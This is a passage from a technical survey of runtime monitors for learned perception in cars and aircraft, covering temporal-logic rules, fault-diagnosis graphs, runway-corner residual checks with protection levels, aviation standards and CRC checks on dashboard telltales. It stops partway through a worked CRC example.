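Temporal logic is a notation for describing how things change over time, with operators such as □ ("always") and ○ ("in the next frame"). A program can evaluate its formulas, and engineers have long used it to monitor a fixed set of signals, such as speed and brake pressure. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) explain in *PerceMon* that this approach doesn't suit perception, because the number of objects varies from frame to frame and a rule may have to compare objects in different frames.

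Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adds the quantifiers "for every object in this frame" (∀) and "there is an object in this frame" (∃), along with functions for an object's class (C) and the detector's confidence in it (P). Spatio-temporal Quality Logic (STQL) extends TQTL with the object's bounding box (BB), the rectangle that the detector draws around it. Formulas can then refer to the area of a box, the overlap of two boxes (⊓) or the distance between them.

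The following formula, in slightly simplified notation, combines the rules against vanishing, changing class and jumping:

□ ∀id₁ [ C(id₁) = cyclist ∧ P(id₁) > 0.7 ⇒ ○ ∃id₂ ( id₂ = id₁ ∧ C(id₂) = cyclist ∧ P(id₂) > 0.6 ∧ Area(BB(id₁) ⊓ BB(id₂)) ≥ 0.3 × Area(BB(id₁)) ) ]

Here BB(id₁) is the box in the earlier frame and BB(id₂) the box in the later one. The formula requires that whenever the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, the next frame contains the same object, still classified as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6, and the new box covers at least 30% of the old one. The confidence values come from a TQTL example that Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) quote in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*. That example requires the classification to last for five frames.

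Suppose a tracker follows object 7 through five frames. The object's box is always 100 pixels wide and moves only sideways, so the overlap in pixels equals the percentage overlap.

| Frame | Class | Confidence | Box, left to right (pixels) | Does the rule hold at this frame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.91 | 200–300 | Yes. In frame 2, the object is still a cyclist and the boxes overlap by 80%. |
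| 2 | Cyclist | 0.88 | 220–320 | No. The box jumps, and the overlap with frame 3 is only 10%. |
| 3 | Cyclist | 0.82 | 310–410 | No. In frame 4, the object is a pedestrian. |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 330–430 | Yes. The rule applies only to cyclists. |
| 5 | Not detected | – | – | Yes. There is no object to check. |

The monitor can't evaluate a frame until the next one arrives, so it raises its alarms at frames 3 and 4. It raises none when the object disappears at frame 5, because by then the detector has classified the cyclist as a pedestrian. Extending the rule to every class would catch this disappearance but would also cause a false alarm whenever somebody walked behind a parked van. A cyclist could also vanish without an alarm if the detector's confidence first dropped to 0.65, since the rule applies only above 0.7.

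The rule is non-learned because an engineer chose every number in it, but the class and confidence it takes as inputs come from a neural network, and the identity number comes from a tracker that may use another network. If the tracker gives the cyclist a new identity number, the monitor raises an alarm even though the detector has found the cyclist in every frame.

### What PerceMon monitored

The program PerceMon evaluates STQL formulas while the perception system runs. It keeps only as many past frames as the formula needs and waits for any later frames the formula refers to. Balakrishnan and colleagues connected it to CARLA, a driving simulator, and monitored YOLO, a neural network that detected objects in camera images, and DeepSORT, which tracked them. In one scenario a cyclist crossed a poorly lit road after sunset, and in the other a partly hidden pedestrian stepped into the road.

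The monitor checked two rules. First, if the detector reports an object with confidence above 0.8 and the object is not near the edge of the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with confidence above 0.7. Second, an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%.

The first rule checks objects in the current frame against earlier frames, so a cyclist who vanishes does not break it. The monitor can raise an alarm only when the cyclist reappears, whether under the old identity number or a new one. The rule also causes a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and YOLO correctly detects them at once with high confidence, because the previous frame did not contain that person.

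The printed formula for the second rule has a mistake. It requires the previous frame to contain some object such that, *if* it is the same object, the boxes overlap. Any different object satisfies this because the "if" condition is false, so the formula would almost never fail with several objects in view. Replacing "if" with "and" gives the rule that Balakrishnan and colleagues describe in words.

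The experiments measured only computing time. With an average of two objects, each rule took about 7 microseconds per frame. With five objects the rules took 14 and 23 microseconds, and with ten they took 0.54 and 0.63 milliseconds. Doubling the number of objects should roughly quadruple the time needed to compare every pair, but from five to ten objects the times rose about 39-fold and 27-fold. Checking a busy street could therefore take far longer than these tests suggest. At ten objects, each rule still needs less than 1% of the time between frames if the camera takes ten images a second. Balakrishnan and colleagues report no rates of missed faults or false alarms, so the study does not show whether the rules catch many errors.

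Kapoor (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, objects to writing rules this way. Turning an image into statements such as "object 7 is a cyclist" requires learned modules that are often resource-intensive and brittle. Kapoor keeps the temporal operators but applies them to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from each image. A rule can then require the scene to stay unlike some example of danger. Such rules can express ideas that are hard to define with boxes and classes, but they rely on a learned measure of similarity, so the monitor itself is partly learned.

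### Working out which module is wrong

A disagreement between two detectors shows that something is wrong, but not which detector to distrust. Antonante and colleagues distinguish fault detection, which is establishing that a fault exists, from fault identification, which is finding its source. Detection is enough to trigger emergency braking, but the car needs identification to keep driving with the sensors that still work. Identification also helps investigators after an accident.

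PerSyS adapts a 1960s method for finding faulty processors in a multiprocessor computer. The monitor represents each module, such as the camera detector or the lidar detector, as a point in a "diagnostic graph". An arrow from one module to another represents a consistency test between them. The method assumes that a fault-free module gives correct test results, while a faulty one may give any result. The monitor then looks for the set of faulty modules that could have produced the observed passes and failures.

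A graph is κ-diagnosable if the monitor can identify every faulty module whenever there are at most κ of them. For n modules, κ can be at most (n − 1)/2, so most modules must be fault-free. At least κ other modules must also test each module, and the way the tests connect groups of modules must meet a further condition.

With three modules, κ can be at most (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Suppose a truck lies in the lane and the monitor compares a camera, a lidar and a radar detector in pairs. For simplicity, assume that detectors that miss the truck agree with one another.

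| Detectors that miss the truck | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Diagnosis, assuming at most one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree | No fault |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Camera is faulty |
| Camera and lidar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Radar is faulty |
| All three | Agree | Agree | Agree | No fault |

If the camera alone misses the truck, the diagnosis is correct. If the camera and lidar both miss it, the pattern is the same as if the radar had reported a truck that wasn't there. The monitor still raises an alarm, so a car that brakes on any alarm would be safe, but a car that ignores the module diagnosed as faulty would discard the radar's detection, which is the only correct one.

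Comparing outputs over time can raise the limit. In PerSyS, each module appears in the graph once for each moment, with additional tests between moments. The object-detection graph has four modules (the three detectors and a fusion module that combines their lists), and its limit is one fault. Adding the previous moment doubles the number of points to eight and raises the limit to two. But a camera that misses the truck at both moments counts as two faults, so the larger graph guarantees identification of only two faults at one moment, or of one module that fails at both.

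The gain is clearer for brief faults. Antonante and colleagues corrupted a simulated car's satellite position for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time, which also made the combined position estimate wrong. PerSyS detected the problem in every test. It never identified both faulty modules when it used data from a single moment, but it identified both 46% of the time when it also used data from the previous moment. The graph covering both moments guaranteed identification of only one fault, not two.

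### The overturned truck in simulation

Antonante and colleagues recreated the Taiwan truck crash in the LGSVL driving simulator, with Baidu's Apollo software driving the car. They ran the scenario in clear daylight, at night, in rain with fog, and in daylight with traffic. Each condition had ten runs, five with a truck lying across the car's lane and five without. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of the runs that had one, and the car crashed 14 times.

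PerSyS compared the obstacle lists from the camera, lidar, radar and fusion module with each other and with the lists from a moment earlier. PerSyS raised a high-severity alarm, which would stop the car, if an unmatched object was in the car's own lane, and a low-severity alarm if it was elsewhere on the road. The monitor did not brake in these tests, so the claim that it would have prevented nearly all the crashes is based on the timing of its alarms.

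On average, high-severity alarms came between 3.65 and 4.17 seconds before impact, depending on the conditions. At 20 m/s, a car covers 73 m in 3.65 seconds, and it needs about 33 m to stop if it decelerates at 6 m/s². The average warning was therefore ample, but it gives little indication of how short the shortest warning was.

The published percentages are harder to interpret. The paper lists "correct critical" results of 100% in clear daylight, 99.42% at night, 94.96% in traffic and 91.53% in rain. In each condition, the "correct critical" and "false critical" results add up to 100%, so they look like shares of the high-severity alarms. If so, about one in twelve of those alarms was false in rain. The percentages don't appear to show what proportion of the crashes had a warning, which is needed to calculate the rate of missed faults.

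The false alarms in rain came from patches of wet road that Apollo reported as obstacles. Low-severity false alarms were much more common, particularly in traffic, where the camera often missed oncoming cars. In some of these cases, the monitor raised an alarm because two modules disagreed, even though Apollo's fusion module had produced the correct output for controlling the car.

### Hand-written and trained diagnosis compared

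The 2022 study by Antonante and colleagues compares several ways of interpreting the same tests. It again used Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, in scenarios that included the overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian, a cyclist and a pair of turkeys. The monitor had 18 hand-written tests, three for each of six pairs of obstacle lists. Within the area that both sensors cover, a test fails if:

- the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles;
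- two matched obstacles are at least 2.5 m apart;
- two matched obstacles have different classes.

The study's deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, a single camera fault explains both failures, whereas the alternative requires faults in both the lidar and the radar. Two simpler methods are also non-learned. One marks both sides of every failed test as faulty. The other marks only the side that engineers ranked as less reliable. Their ranking, from most to least reliable, is radar, fusion, lidar and camera.

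The other methods are learned. A factor graph is a probabilistic model that accounts for how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, and the researchers estimated these rates from 1,320 training samples. They also trained four graph neural networks to predict the faults from the test results. The table gives the accuracy on single moments, with GraphSAGE as the best of the four networks at identification.

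| Method | Learned? | Identifying the faults | Detecting whether any output is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark both sides | No | 84.85% | 89.09% |
| Mark the less reliable side | No | 92.39% | 89.09% |
| Smallest set of faults | No | 91.06% | 89.09% |
| Factor graph | Yes | 93.30% | 88.48% |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 92.84% | 89.09% |

Training slightly improved fault identification but not detection. The difference between 88.48% and 89.09% is one of the 165 test samples. The factor graph sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm, whereas the non-learned methods report a fault whenever any test fails. Antonante and colleagues also conclude that a simple method suffices for detection. These results give no reason to prefer a learned method for a monitor whose only response is to brake.

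The identification figures overstate how well the methods find faults, because most possible faults are absent most of the time and a method gets credit for each one it correctly leaves out. The factor graph found only 67% of the faults that were present. The samples also came from a small set of simulated scenarios and were taken 0.3 seconds apart. If neighbouring samples ended up in both the training and the test data, the learned methods had an advantage they would not have on a real road.

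The number of simultaneous faults that the deterministic method is mathematically guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are. It is five if every test fails exactly when it should, and three if a test might pass when everything it checks is faulty, as when two detectors miss the same truck. In their experiments, Antonante and colleagues assumed more cautiously that a test might pass whenever anything it checks is faulty. The guaranteed number is then zero, so the method's accuracy has been shown only by experiment.

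### A function monitor for two detectors

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler monitor that compares only two sources, a camera detector and a lidar detector. The monitor calculates a safety-critical area around the car from its speed, steering angle and other measurements, then compares the class, distance, width and height of the objects that each detector reports inside this area. If an object has no match within the permitted differences, the monitor reports that the two detectors' object lists are inconsistent.

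The two sensors produce data at different rates, so the monitor allows some time to match each object. In the published algorithm, the check fails only when an unmatched object is older than a time limit. A longer limit prevents false alarms caused by slow data but also delays correct alarms.

The comparison rule and the area calculation are hand-written, but both object detectors are learned. Both are versions of YOLO Nano, a small neural network that finds objects in images. These networks don't measure distance, so the researchers calculated it from the lidar camera's measurements. The description suggests that the distances in both lists came from this camera. If so, comparing the lists would not reveal a fault in its distance readings.

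Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. They first placed a wooden dummy outside the critical area, where only the lidar camera could detect it, and the monitor correctly ignored the disagreement. When they moved the dummy inside the area, still out of the other camera's view, the monitor reported an inconsistency. Finally, they placed a traffic light where both sensors detected it, and the monitor reported that the lists were consistent.

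These tests show that the program follows its rule when nothing moves, but they don't measure error rates. Aslam and colleagues left moving objects and the car's response to an alarm for future work. The PerSyS simulations are older but provide much stronger evidence about driving.

### When every detector misses the same object

The 2022 study includes a simulated deer crossing the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor (using the learned factor graph) raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres, neither the lidar nor the camera detector reported it, so their outputs agreed and the monitor stopped reporting a fault while the car was still approaching the deer. The alarm returned when the deer came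 back into the radar's view.

A rule with some memory could have covered this gap, because the radar had detected the deer a moment earlier. No such rule helps if the object was never detected. Suppose an overturned truck blocks the lane and the camera, lidar and radar detectors all miss it in five consecutive frames. All three obstacle lists are empty, so every comparison between them passes. The temporal formula also holds, because a rule about every detected cyclist or truck is true of an empty list. The smallest set of faults that explains the results is the empty set, and Aslam and colleagues' monitor explicitly treats two empty lists as consistent.

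If every detector misses a truck in every frame, the lists of detected objects are the same as they would be for an empty road, so no rule that uses only those lists can detect the error. Such a rule also can't reject a false obstacle that every detector reports in the same place. Perception Simplex can still find the truck because it applies its geometric algorithm directly to the lidar points, which include reflections from the truck even if a network fails to recognise it.

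A monitor could also use sources outside the car. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose combining the objects that nearby vehicles and roadside sensors detect into a shared description of the road. A monitor would compare each car's own list with this description and could find objects that the car had missed. A roadside camera might have a clear view of a truck that is hidden from the car, but a second car with the same network could easily make the same mistake as the first. The description would also include people and vehicles that transmit their own locations, even if no detector recognised them. Castelino and colleagues suggest testing the idea in simulation and warn that a monitor outside the vehicle might not respond quickly enough.

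## Checking vision-based taxiing and landing in aircraft

A runway's position, length and width are known in advance, unlike the location of an overturned truck blocking a road. Aircraft also usually carry satellite and inertial navigation, which do not need a camera. If a neural network estimates an aircraft's position from an image, a monitor can therefore compare the estimate with a known object or a separate measurement, much as a display monitor can compare a symbol with a stored icon. These checks only concern the aircraft's position, so they would not detect a vehicle parked on the runway.

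### Four monitors for a taxiing network

TaxiNet is an experimental network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway or runway. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), it outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft and the centreline in degrees (the heading error). A controller uses both to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

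Developers of aviation software normally follow DO-178C, a standard under which they must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) points out that developers cannot trace a neural network's code back to requirements. The paper therefore presents a version of the Simplex architecture in which four monitors surround a neural network used for taxiing.

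| Monitor | Method | Use | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity over time to estimate the cross-track error | Preferred estimate | No |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position | No |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration over time | When GPS and computer vision are both unavailable | No |
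| Network confidence | Checks whether the network's input resembles its training data | To let the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping | Yes, because it depends on the training data |

The GPS and inertial estimates drift. A steady velocity error of 0.05 m/s puts the GPS estimate 3 m off after a minute, which is twice Boeing's limit. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the inertial estimate 0.5 m off after 10 seconds and 18 m off after a minute. Computer vision doesn't drift, so it can reset the GPS position. The inertial monitor takes its starting value from either the vision or the GPS estimate, whichever is better.

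If the vision algorithm follows a crack in the tarmac instead of the centreline, these corrections pass its error to the GPS estimate at the next reset. Glare could also disable both the vision monitor and the network if they share a camera.

A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. A "contingency manager" then uses the chosen estimate to command NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, based on how far the aircraft is from the centreline now and how far from it the aircraft would be if it braked to a stop.

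Suppose an aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s is on the centreline but pointing 5° away from it, and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, which leaves it 25 × sin 5° ≈ 2.2 m from the line, outside Boeing's limit. At 5 m/s it needs only 6.25 m and ends up about 0.5 m from the line. Slowing down can therefore remove the need for a full stop, which would block the runway. Cofer adds that slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and allows the monitor's uncertainty to fall.

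The three non-learned monitors check the aircraft's position rather than the network's output, so they may not detect a wrong output until it has begun to steer the aircraft off course. This delay is tolerable during taxiing, when the aircraft is slow and can stop.

To test the design, Cofer's team deliberately trained networks badly and had them guide the aircraft. They trained one network only on morning images and tested it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and maintained safety in both cases. This shows that the monitor can work, but its reliability is unclear because Cofer does not give the number of runs or the rates of missed faults and needless stops.

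The team also generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they meet them. The proof covers the switching logic but not the accuracy of the position estimates. Cofer raises the more general question of whether engineers can always find monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because the position estimates use well-understood methods and the fallback is to brake.

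Other researchers have obtained checks for TaxiNet automatically. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a guard that is learned, because a program extracted its rules from the network. The system aborts after the check fails a set number of times in a row. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* proposes generating the conditions that a network's outputs must satisfy to keep the whole system safe, then using them as a monitor. This monitor would be non-learned if the conditions came only from models of the controller and the aircraft.

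### How precisely an image fixes the distance to a runway

During a landing approach, the camera must measure distances of several kilometres. An object of width W at distance Z appears w = fW/Z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 4,000 pixels, a runway 45 m wide appears 4,000 × 45 / 3,000 = 60 pixels wide from 3,000 m away.

The landing system calculates distance from the measured runway width, using Z = fW/w. At 3,000 m, the runway is 60 pixels wide. If the network measures 61 pixels, the estimate is 2,951 m, and if it measures 59, the estimate is 3,051 m, so a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about 50 m. At 1,500 m, the runway is 120 pixels wide and the same error changes the estimate by only about 12.5 m. Sideways position is much easier to measure. If the aircraft's heading is known, moving the whole runway one pixel sideways in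 the image at 3,000 m changes the estimated position by 0.75 m.

A simple monitor could use the GPS distance to calculate how wide the runway should look. If the GPS distance is 3,000 m and the tolerance is 3 pixels, the monitor accepts widths from 57 to 63 pixels, which correspond to distances from 3,158 m to 2,857 m.

The check also relies on the runway database. If the database gives the width as 45 m but the runway is 60 m wide, a runway that appears 60 pixels wide in the image is 4,000 m away, not 3,000 m.

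### Checking whether the detected corners fit the runway

Vision-based landing is especially attractive where GPS is jammed or unreliable, but then a monitor can't use GPS either. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, developed a check that needs only the image, the camera's properties and the surveyed position of the runway. Their network locates the four runway corners in the image. It also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate, which is an estimate of the likely error in pixels. The check then works as follows:

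1. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation, together called the pose, from which the surveyed corners would appear closest to the network's points. Points with smaller standard deviations count for more.
2. The program calculates where the surveyed corners would appear in an image taken from that pose.
3. It measures the gaps between these positions and the network's points. The gaps are called residuals.
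4. It divides each residual by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the total exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects all four points.

The corners provide eight coordinates, while the pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. Wrongly placed corners therefore usually do not fit any pose exactly. If the pixel errors follow a normal distribution with the stated standard deviations, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. The probability that it exceeds a threshold T is then e^(−T/2).

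To limit false alarms to one image in 100,000, engineers would set T = −2 ln(0.00001) ≈ 23. The monitor would then accept a combined residual of up to √23 ≈ 4.8 standard deviations. Valentin and colleagues' networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. At 30 images a second, this threshold would still produce about one false alarm an hour. (The paper's printed algorithm has the decision the wrong way round and would reject the corners that fit best, but the accompanying text gives the correct rule.)

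The decision rule is non-learned, but both its main inputs come from the network. The monitor raises too many false alarms if the network's standard deviations are too small, and misses more faults if they are too large.

Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing each standard deviation by about 20%. By their own formula, this would make the test less sensitive to faults, because it divides the total by 1.2² = 1.44. They argue instead that it's safer for the standard deviations to be slightly too large than too small because this keeps the test sensitive. The increase may still be sensible, because it also widens any error bound calculated from the standard deviations.

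The researchers used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public collection of runway images. In one example, the network placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. No pose fitted both ends, so the monitor rejected the points. The researchers then shifted the far end by 184 m in all the validation images and repeated the calculation. The totals were clearly separate from those for the unaltered predictions.

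This result is encouraging for large errors, but the researchers tested only one kind and size of fault and give no rate of missed faults. They also say the method needs further validation on real-world images.

Geometry suggests such faults are harder to detect from farther away. Suppose the runway in the earlier example is 3,000 m long. Its far end is then 6,000 m from the camera and 30 pixels wide. Placing it 184 m too close makes it only about one pixel wider. On a 3° approach, the error also moves the far end about three pixels down the image, but a slightly different height and pitch angle would account for that shift. Valentin and colleagues combined the results for all distances, so it is unclear how far from the runway the check remains effective.

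The check also can't detect a set of errors that fits another pose. Valentin and colleagues note that if the pixel errors of all the corners are perfectly correlated, the residuals can be zero even though the points are wrong. For example, if the network locates the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the corners fit perfectly, but the estimated position is wrong by the distance between the two runways. A comparison with GPS would reveal the mistake if GPS were working.

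### Protection levels

Valentin and colleagues adapted their check from Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM), a procedure used in satellite navigation. A GPS receiver has to calculate four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error. If it receives signals from more than four satellites, it can check whether all the measurements fit one position. A faulty clock on one satellite usually makes the measurements disagree.

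Passing the test doesn't prove that the position is accurate, since a fault may be too small to detect or the faulty measurements may be consistent with a wrong position. Aircraft navigation systems therefore also calculate a protection level, which is an upper bound on the position error that holds with a specified probability even if there is an undetected fault. The system compares this with an alert limit, the largest error that would be safe for the operation. The aircraft may use the position if the protection level is below the alert limit. Otherwise, the system declares the position unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. This can happen without any sign of a fault, because the measurements may be too weak to rule out a dangerous error.

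Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derived protection levels for the runway method. For each direction, the formula is

protection level = gλ + kσ.

The term kσ accounts for ordinary measurement noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the position error and k depends on the permitted risk. The term gλ accounts for an undetected fault, where λ is the size of a misfit that the residual test would miss only with the permitted probability. The factor g converts this misfit into a position error, assuming the fault affects the worst corner in the worst direction.

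Bruvik and colleagues set the total permitted risk at 1 in 100,000 and assumed that each corner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty. Half of that risk, 0.000005, goes to undetected faults. The chance that one of the four corners is faulty is about 0.0004, so the test may miss at most 0.000005/0.0004, or one fault in 80. With the threshold above, this makes λ about 7 and k about 4.6.

A test of the formula used a simulated runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with a standard deviation of one pixel in each coordinate. At 2 km, the protection level for distance along the approach was more than 700 m. For sideways position and height, the protection levels were between 24 and 52 m. On a 3° approach, a distance error of 700 m makes the intended height wrong by about 37 m.

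In this set-up, a one-pixel error in the runway's width changes the distance estimate by only about 11 m at 2 km. The protection level is far larger because it has to cover rare noise and an undetected wrong corner. Also, when a camera faces the runway head-on, moving forward and changing pitch alter the image in nearly the same way, so the solver's estimate can easily mix up the two.

The protection levels fell sharply when Bruvik and colleagues assumed that another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation. At 2 km, the levels were under 140 m for distance, about 2.5 m for sideways position and about 6 m for height. However, they treated the supplied orientation as exact. At that distance, a pitch error of 0.1° shifts the runway in the image as much as a height change of about 3.5 m would, which is more than half of the 6 m protection level.

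Adding points along the runway edges also lowered the protection level. At 1 km, the protection level for distance fell from more than 400 m with four points to about 32 m with 20 and less than 26 m with 30. In theory, the part of the protection level that covers noise is proportional to n^(−1/2) for n points, while the part that covers faults falls faster, as n^(−3/4). Both parts are proportional to the pixel noise, so halving the noise halves the protection level.

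All these figures depend on the assumed fault rate. Satellite operators have historical records of faults, but Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable data exist for networks that locate runway corners. They used no real images and left measuring the fault rate for future work.

With four corners, the method can handle only one faulty corner at a time, because two faulty corners leave only four good coordinates to determine six unknowns. If corners fail independently with probability p, the chance that at least two fail in the same image is about 6p². This is negligible at the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000. But if each corner fails more often than about once in 775 images, double faults alone exceed the permitted risk, and the method can't give a valid protection level.

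Corners may not fail independently either. When Valentin and colleagues' network misplaced the far end of the runway, it presumably moved both far corners together. The four-corner protection level doesn't cover such mistakes, and if they were as common as the assumed single-corner faults, they alone would exceed the total permitted risk. Covering pairs of faulty points requires at least five points and produces larger protection levels, though the difference shrinks as more points are added.

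### What standards and regulators say about monitors

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for "run-time assurance", the aviation term for designs like Simplex. Cofer's design draws on the first edition, from 2017. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the draft of the second edition. The draft calls the untrusted component the "complex function" and surrounds it with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. ASTM's summary of the 2021 edition lists the same parts.

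The draft allows a monitor to check either the behaviour of the whole aircraft, as Cofer's position monitors do, or the complex function itself, as the runway residual check does. In both cases, it sets conditions that affect how engineers can use monitors with neural networks:

- The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the same assurance level that the complex function's task requires. If the task is critical enough to require level A, so must they.
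- For every condition in which the complex function operates, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Otherwise, the designers must add one or forbid operation in that condition. This is harder to achieve in flight, where an aircraft can't simply stop.
- The monitor must not use unassured data directly. The input manager has to validate the data and check their consistency first.

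The last condition is a problem for the runway residual check because the network supplies both the corner positions and their standard deviations. If the network reported a very large standard deviation for a misplaced corner, the monitor would give that corner little weight and might accept it. An input manager could reject standard deviations outside fixed limits, but engineers would still have to justify those limits.

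Nagarajan and colleagues' account does not rule out a learned monitor, but the manufacturer would have to show that it works to the required level. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes the same arrangement, with assured monitors that receive trusted inputs, and notes that real systems may need a hierarchy of several monitors and fallbacks.

F3269 is an industry standard, not a law. Such a standard gains regulatory force when an aviation authority accepts it as a "means of compliance", a way for a manufacturer to show that it has met the authority's binding rules. ASTM (2026) refers to this process in a proposal for another aircraft standard. In 2020, Cofer described a more ambitious goal for F3269, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would agree that monitors built to the standard were sufficient, and manufacturers could then update the complex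 function without having the aircraft recertified.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with non-binding guidance for machine-learning applications. Valentin and colleagues cite it in support of monitoring a system's safety after deployment as well as verifying it beforehand. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that Boeing has demonstrated learned taxiing and runway-safety systems in a joint project with EASA to establish what the regulatory requirements should be. This suggests that EASA had not yet settled them.

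The US FAA sponsored a year-long research project on a neural network that guides landings. The resulting report analyses flight tests and applies a "W-shaped" development process, which adds steps for the training data and the trained model to conventional software development. The report's findings do not bind manufacturers.

In 2019, the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee, which is preparing a more general standard for aviation systems with machine learning (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025. That same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed it as under development, and the working group's EUROCAE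 page gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

ARP6983 therefore appears to still be a draft, and publication alone would not make it binding. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), which supplements an existing standard for developing aircraft systems, describes its contents as recommendations rather than regulatory requirements. ARP6983 will probably have a similar status unless aviation authorities adopt it as a means of compliance.

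## Checking a display against a known image

Designers fix a brake telltale's shape, colour and position in advance, so a monitor can require the telltale's pixels to match a stored reference exactly. This would be impossible with a camera's view of a runway. Engineers still have to decide at what point before the screen to read the pixels, and how to tell the monitor which telltale should be lit.

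### From the brake message to the panel

In *Digital Cluster and Safety Concept on AM62x*, Bhargav, Muralidharan and Pande of Texas Instruments say that telltales typically have to meet ASIL B. They list three hazards: a telltale may be missing when the driver needs it, appear in a faulty form, or light up when nothing is wrong. Any of these can arise at several points between the brake system and the driver's eye.

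| Step | What happens | Possible fault | Where a check can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The brake controller reports a failure over the vehicle's network | The message is wrong, late or missing | A CRC and a counter on each message, or a second source |
| Drawing | A program copies the brake symbol into an image buffer | Wrong symbol, wrong place or no symbol | A CRC of the finished region |
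| Blending | Hardware combines this buffer with the rest of the picture | Another layer covers the symbol or shows through it | A CRC calculated after blending |
| Display controller | The controller sends out finished pictures, often 60 a second | It keeps sending an old picture | A comparison of successive pictures |
| Link | A cable carries the pixels to the panel | Corrupted pixels or lost pictures | A CRC and a counter checked at the receiving end |
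| Panel | The panel turns the pixel values into light | Wrong brightness or colour | Light sensors or current measurements |

A check covers only the faults that occur before it reads the pixels. If the display controller calculates the CRC, a damaged cable can still corrupt the symbol afterwards. *Improving Functional Safety of Automotive Video Data Transmission and Processing Systems* (Conrad, Langner and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that includes the cable. The display and the component that generates the image each calculate CRCs for up to four regions, and the system compares the two sets. The paper estimates that this detects at least 99% of image corruption.

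Even this check does not cover the panel itself. According to Conrad and colleagues, current displays monitor their supply voltages and digital signals, on the assumption that a panel receiving correct data and working within its limits shows the right picture. Both this monitoring and the driver can miss some faults, such as wrong grey levels.

### How the CRC check works

Bernal, Joncas and Bellamy (2020), in *The Future of Safety in the Digital Cockpit*, call a CRC comparison for a small screen region the most common way to check safety-related content. Qt Safe Renderer, a commercial package for drawing telltales, does it as follows, according to Qt's *Output Verification*:

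1. While engineers are preparing the software, a layout tool calculates a "golden" CRC for each telltale and stores it in a file. It calculates one value for the visible symbol and another for the plain background that replaces it when it is off.
2. In the car, the display hardware calculates a CRC from the actual pixels in the telltale's region, after blending.
3. A separate monitor program looks up the golden CRC for the state the telltale should be in and compares the two numbers.
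4. If they differ, the monitor reports a failure. The car manufacturer decides what happens next.

The value for the hidden state lets the monitor catch a telltale that lights up or stays on by mistake.

A CRC is the remainder from a kind of long division. For example, the correct row of eight pixels from a symbol might be 00111100, where 1 is a lit pixel and 0 is a dark one. To get a four-digit CRC, we add four zeros to the end of the row and choose a fixed five-digit divisor, here 10011. We line up the start of the divisor with the first 1 in the row, then replace each digit above the divisor with 0 if the two digits match and 1 if they differ. We repeat this until every digit before the last four is 0, and those last four digits are the CRC.

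| | Correct row | Fifth pixel dark |
|---|---|---|
| Row with four zeros added | 001111000000 | 001101000000 |
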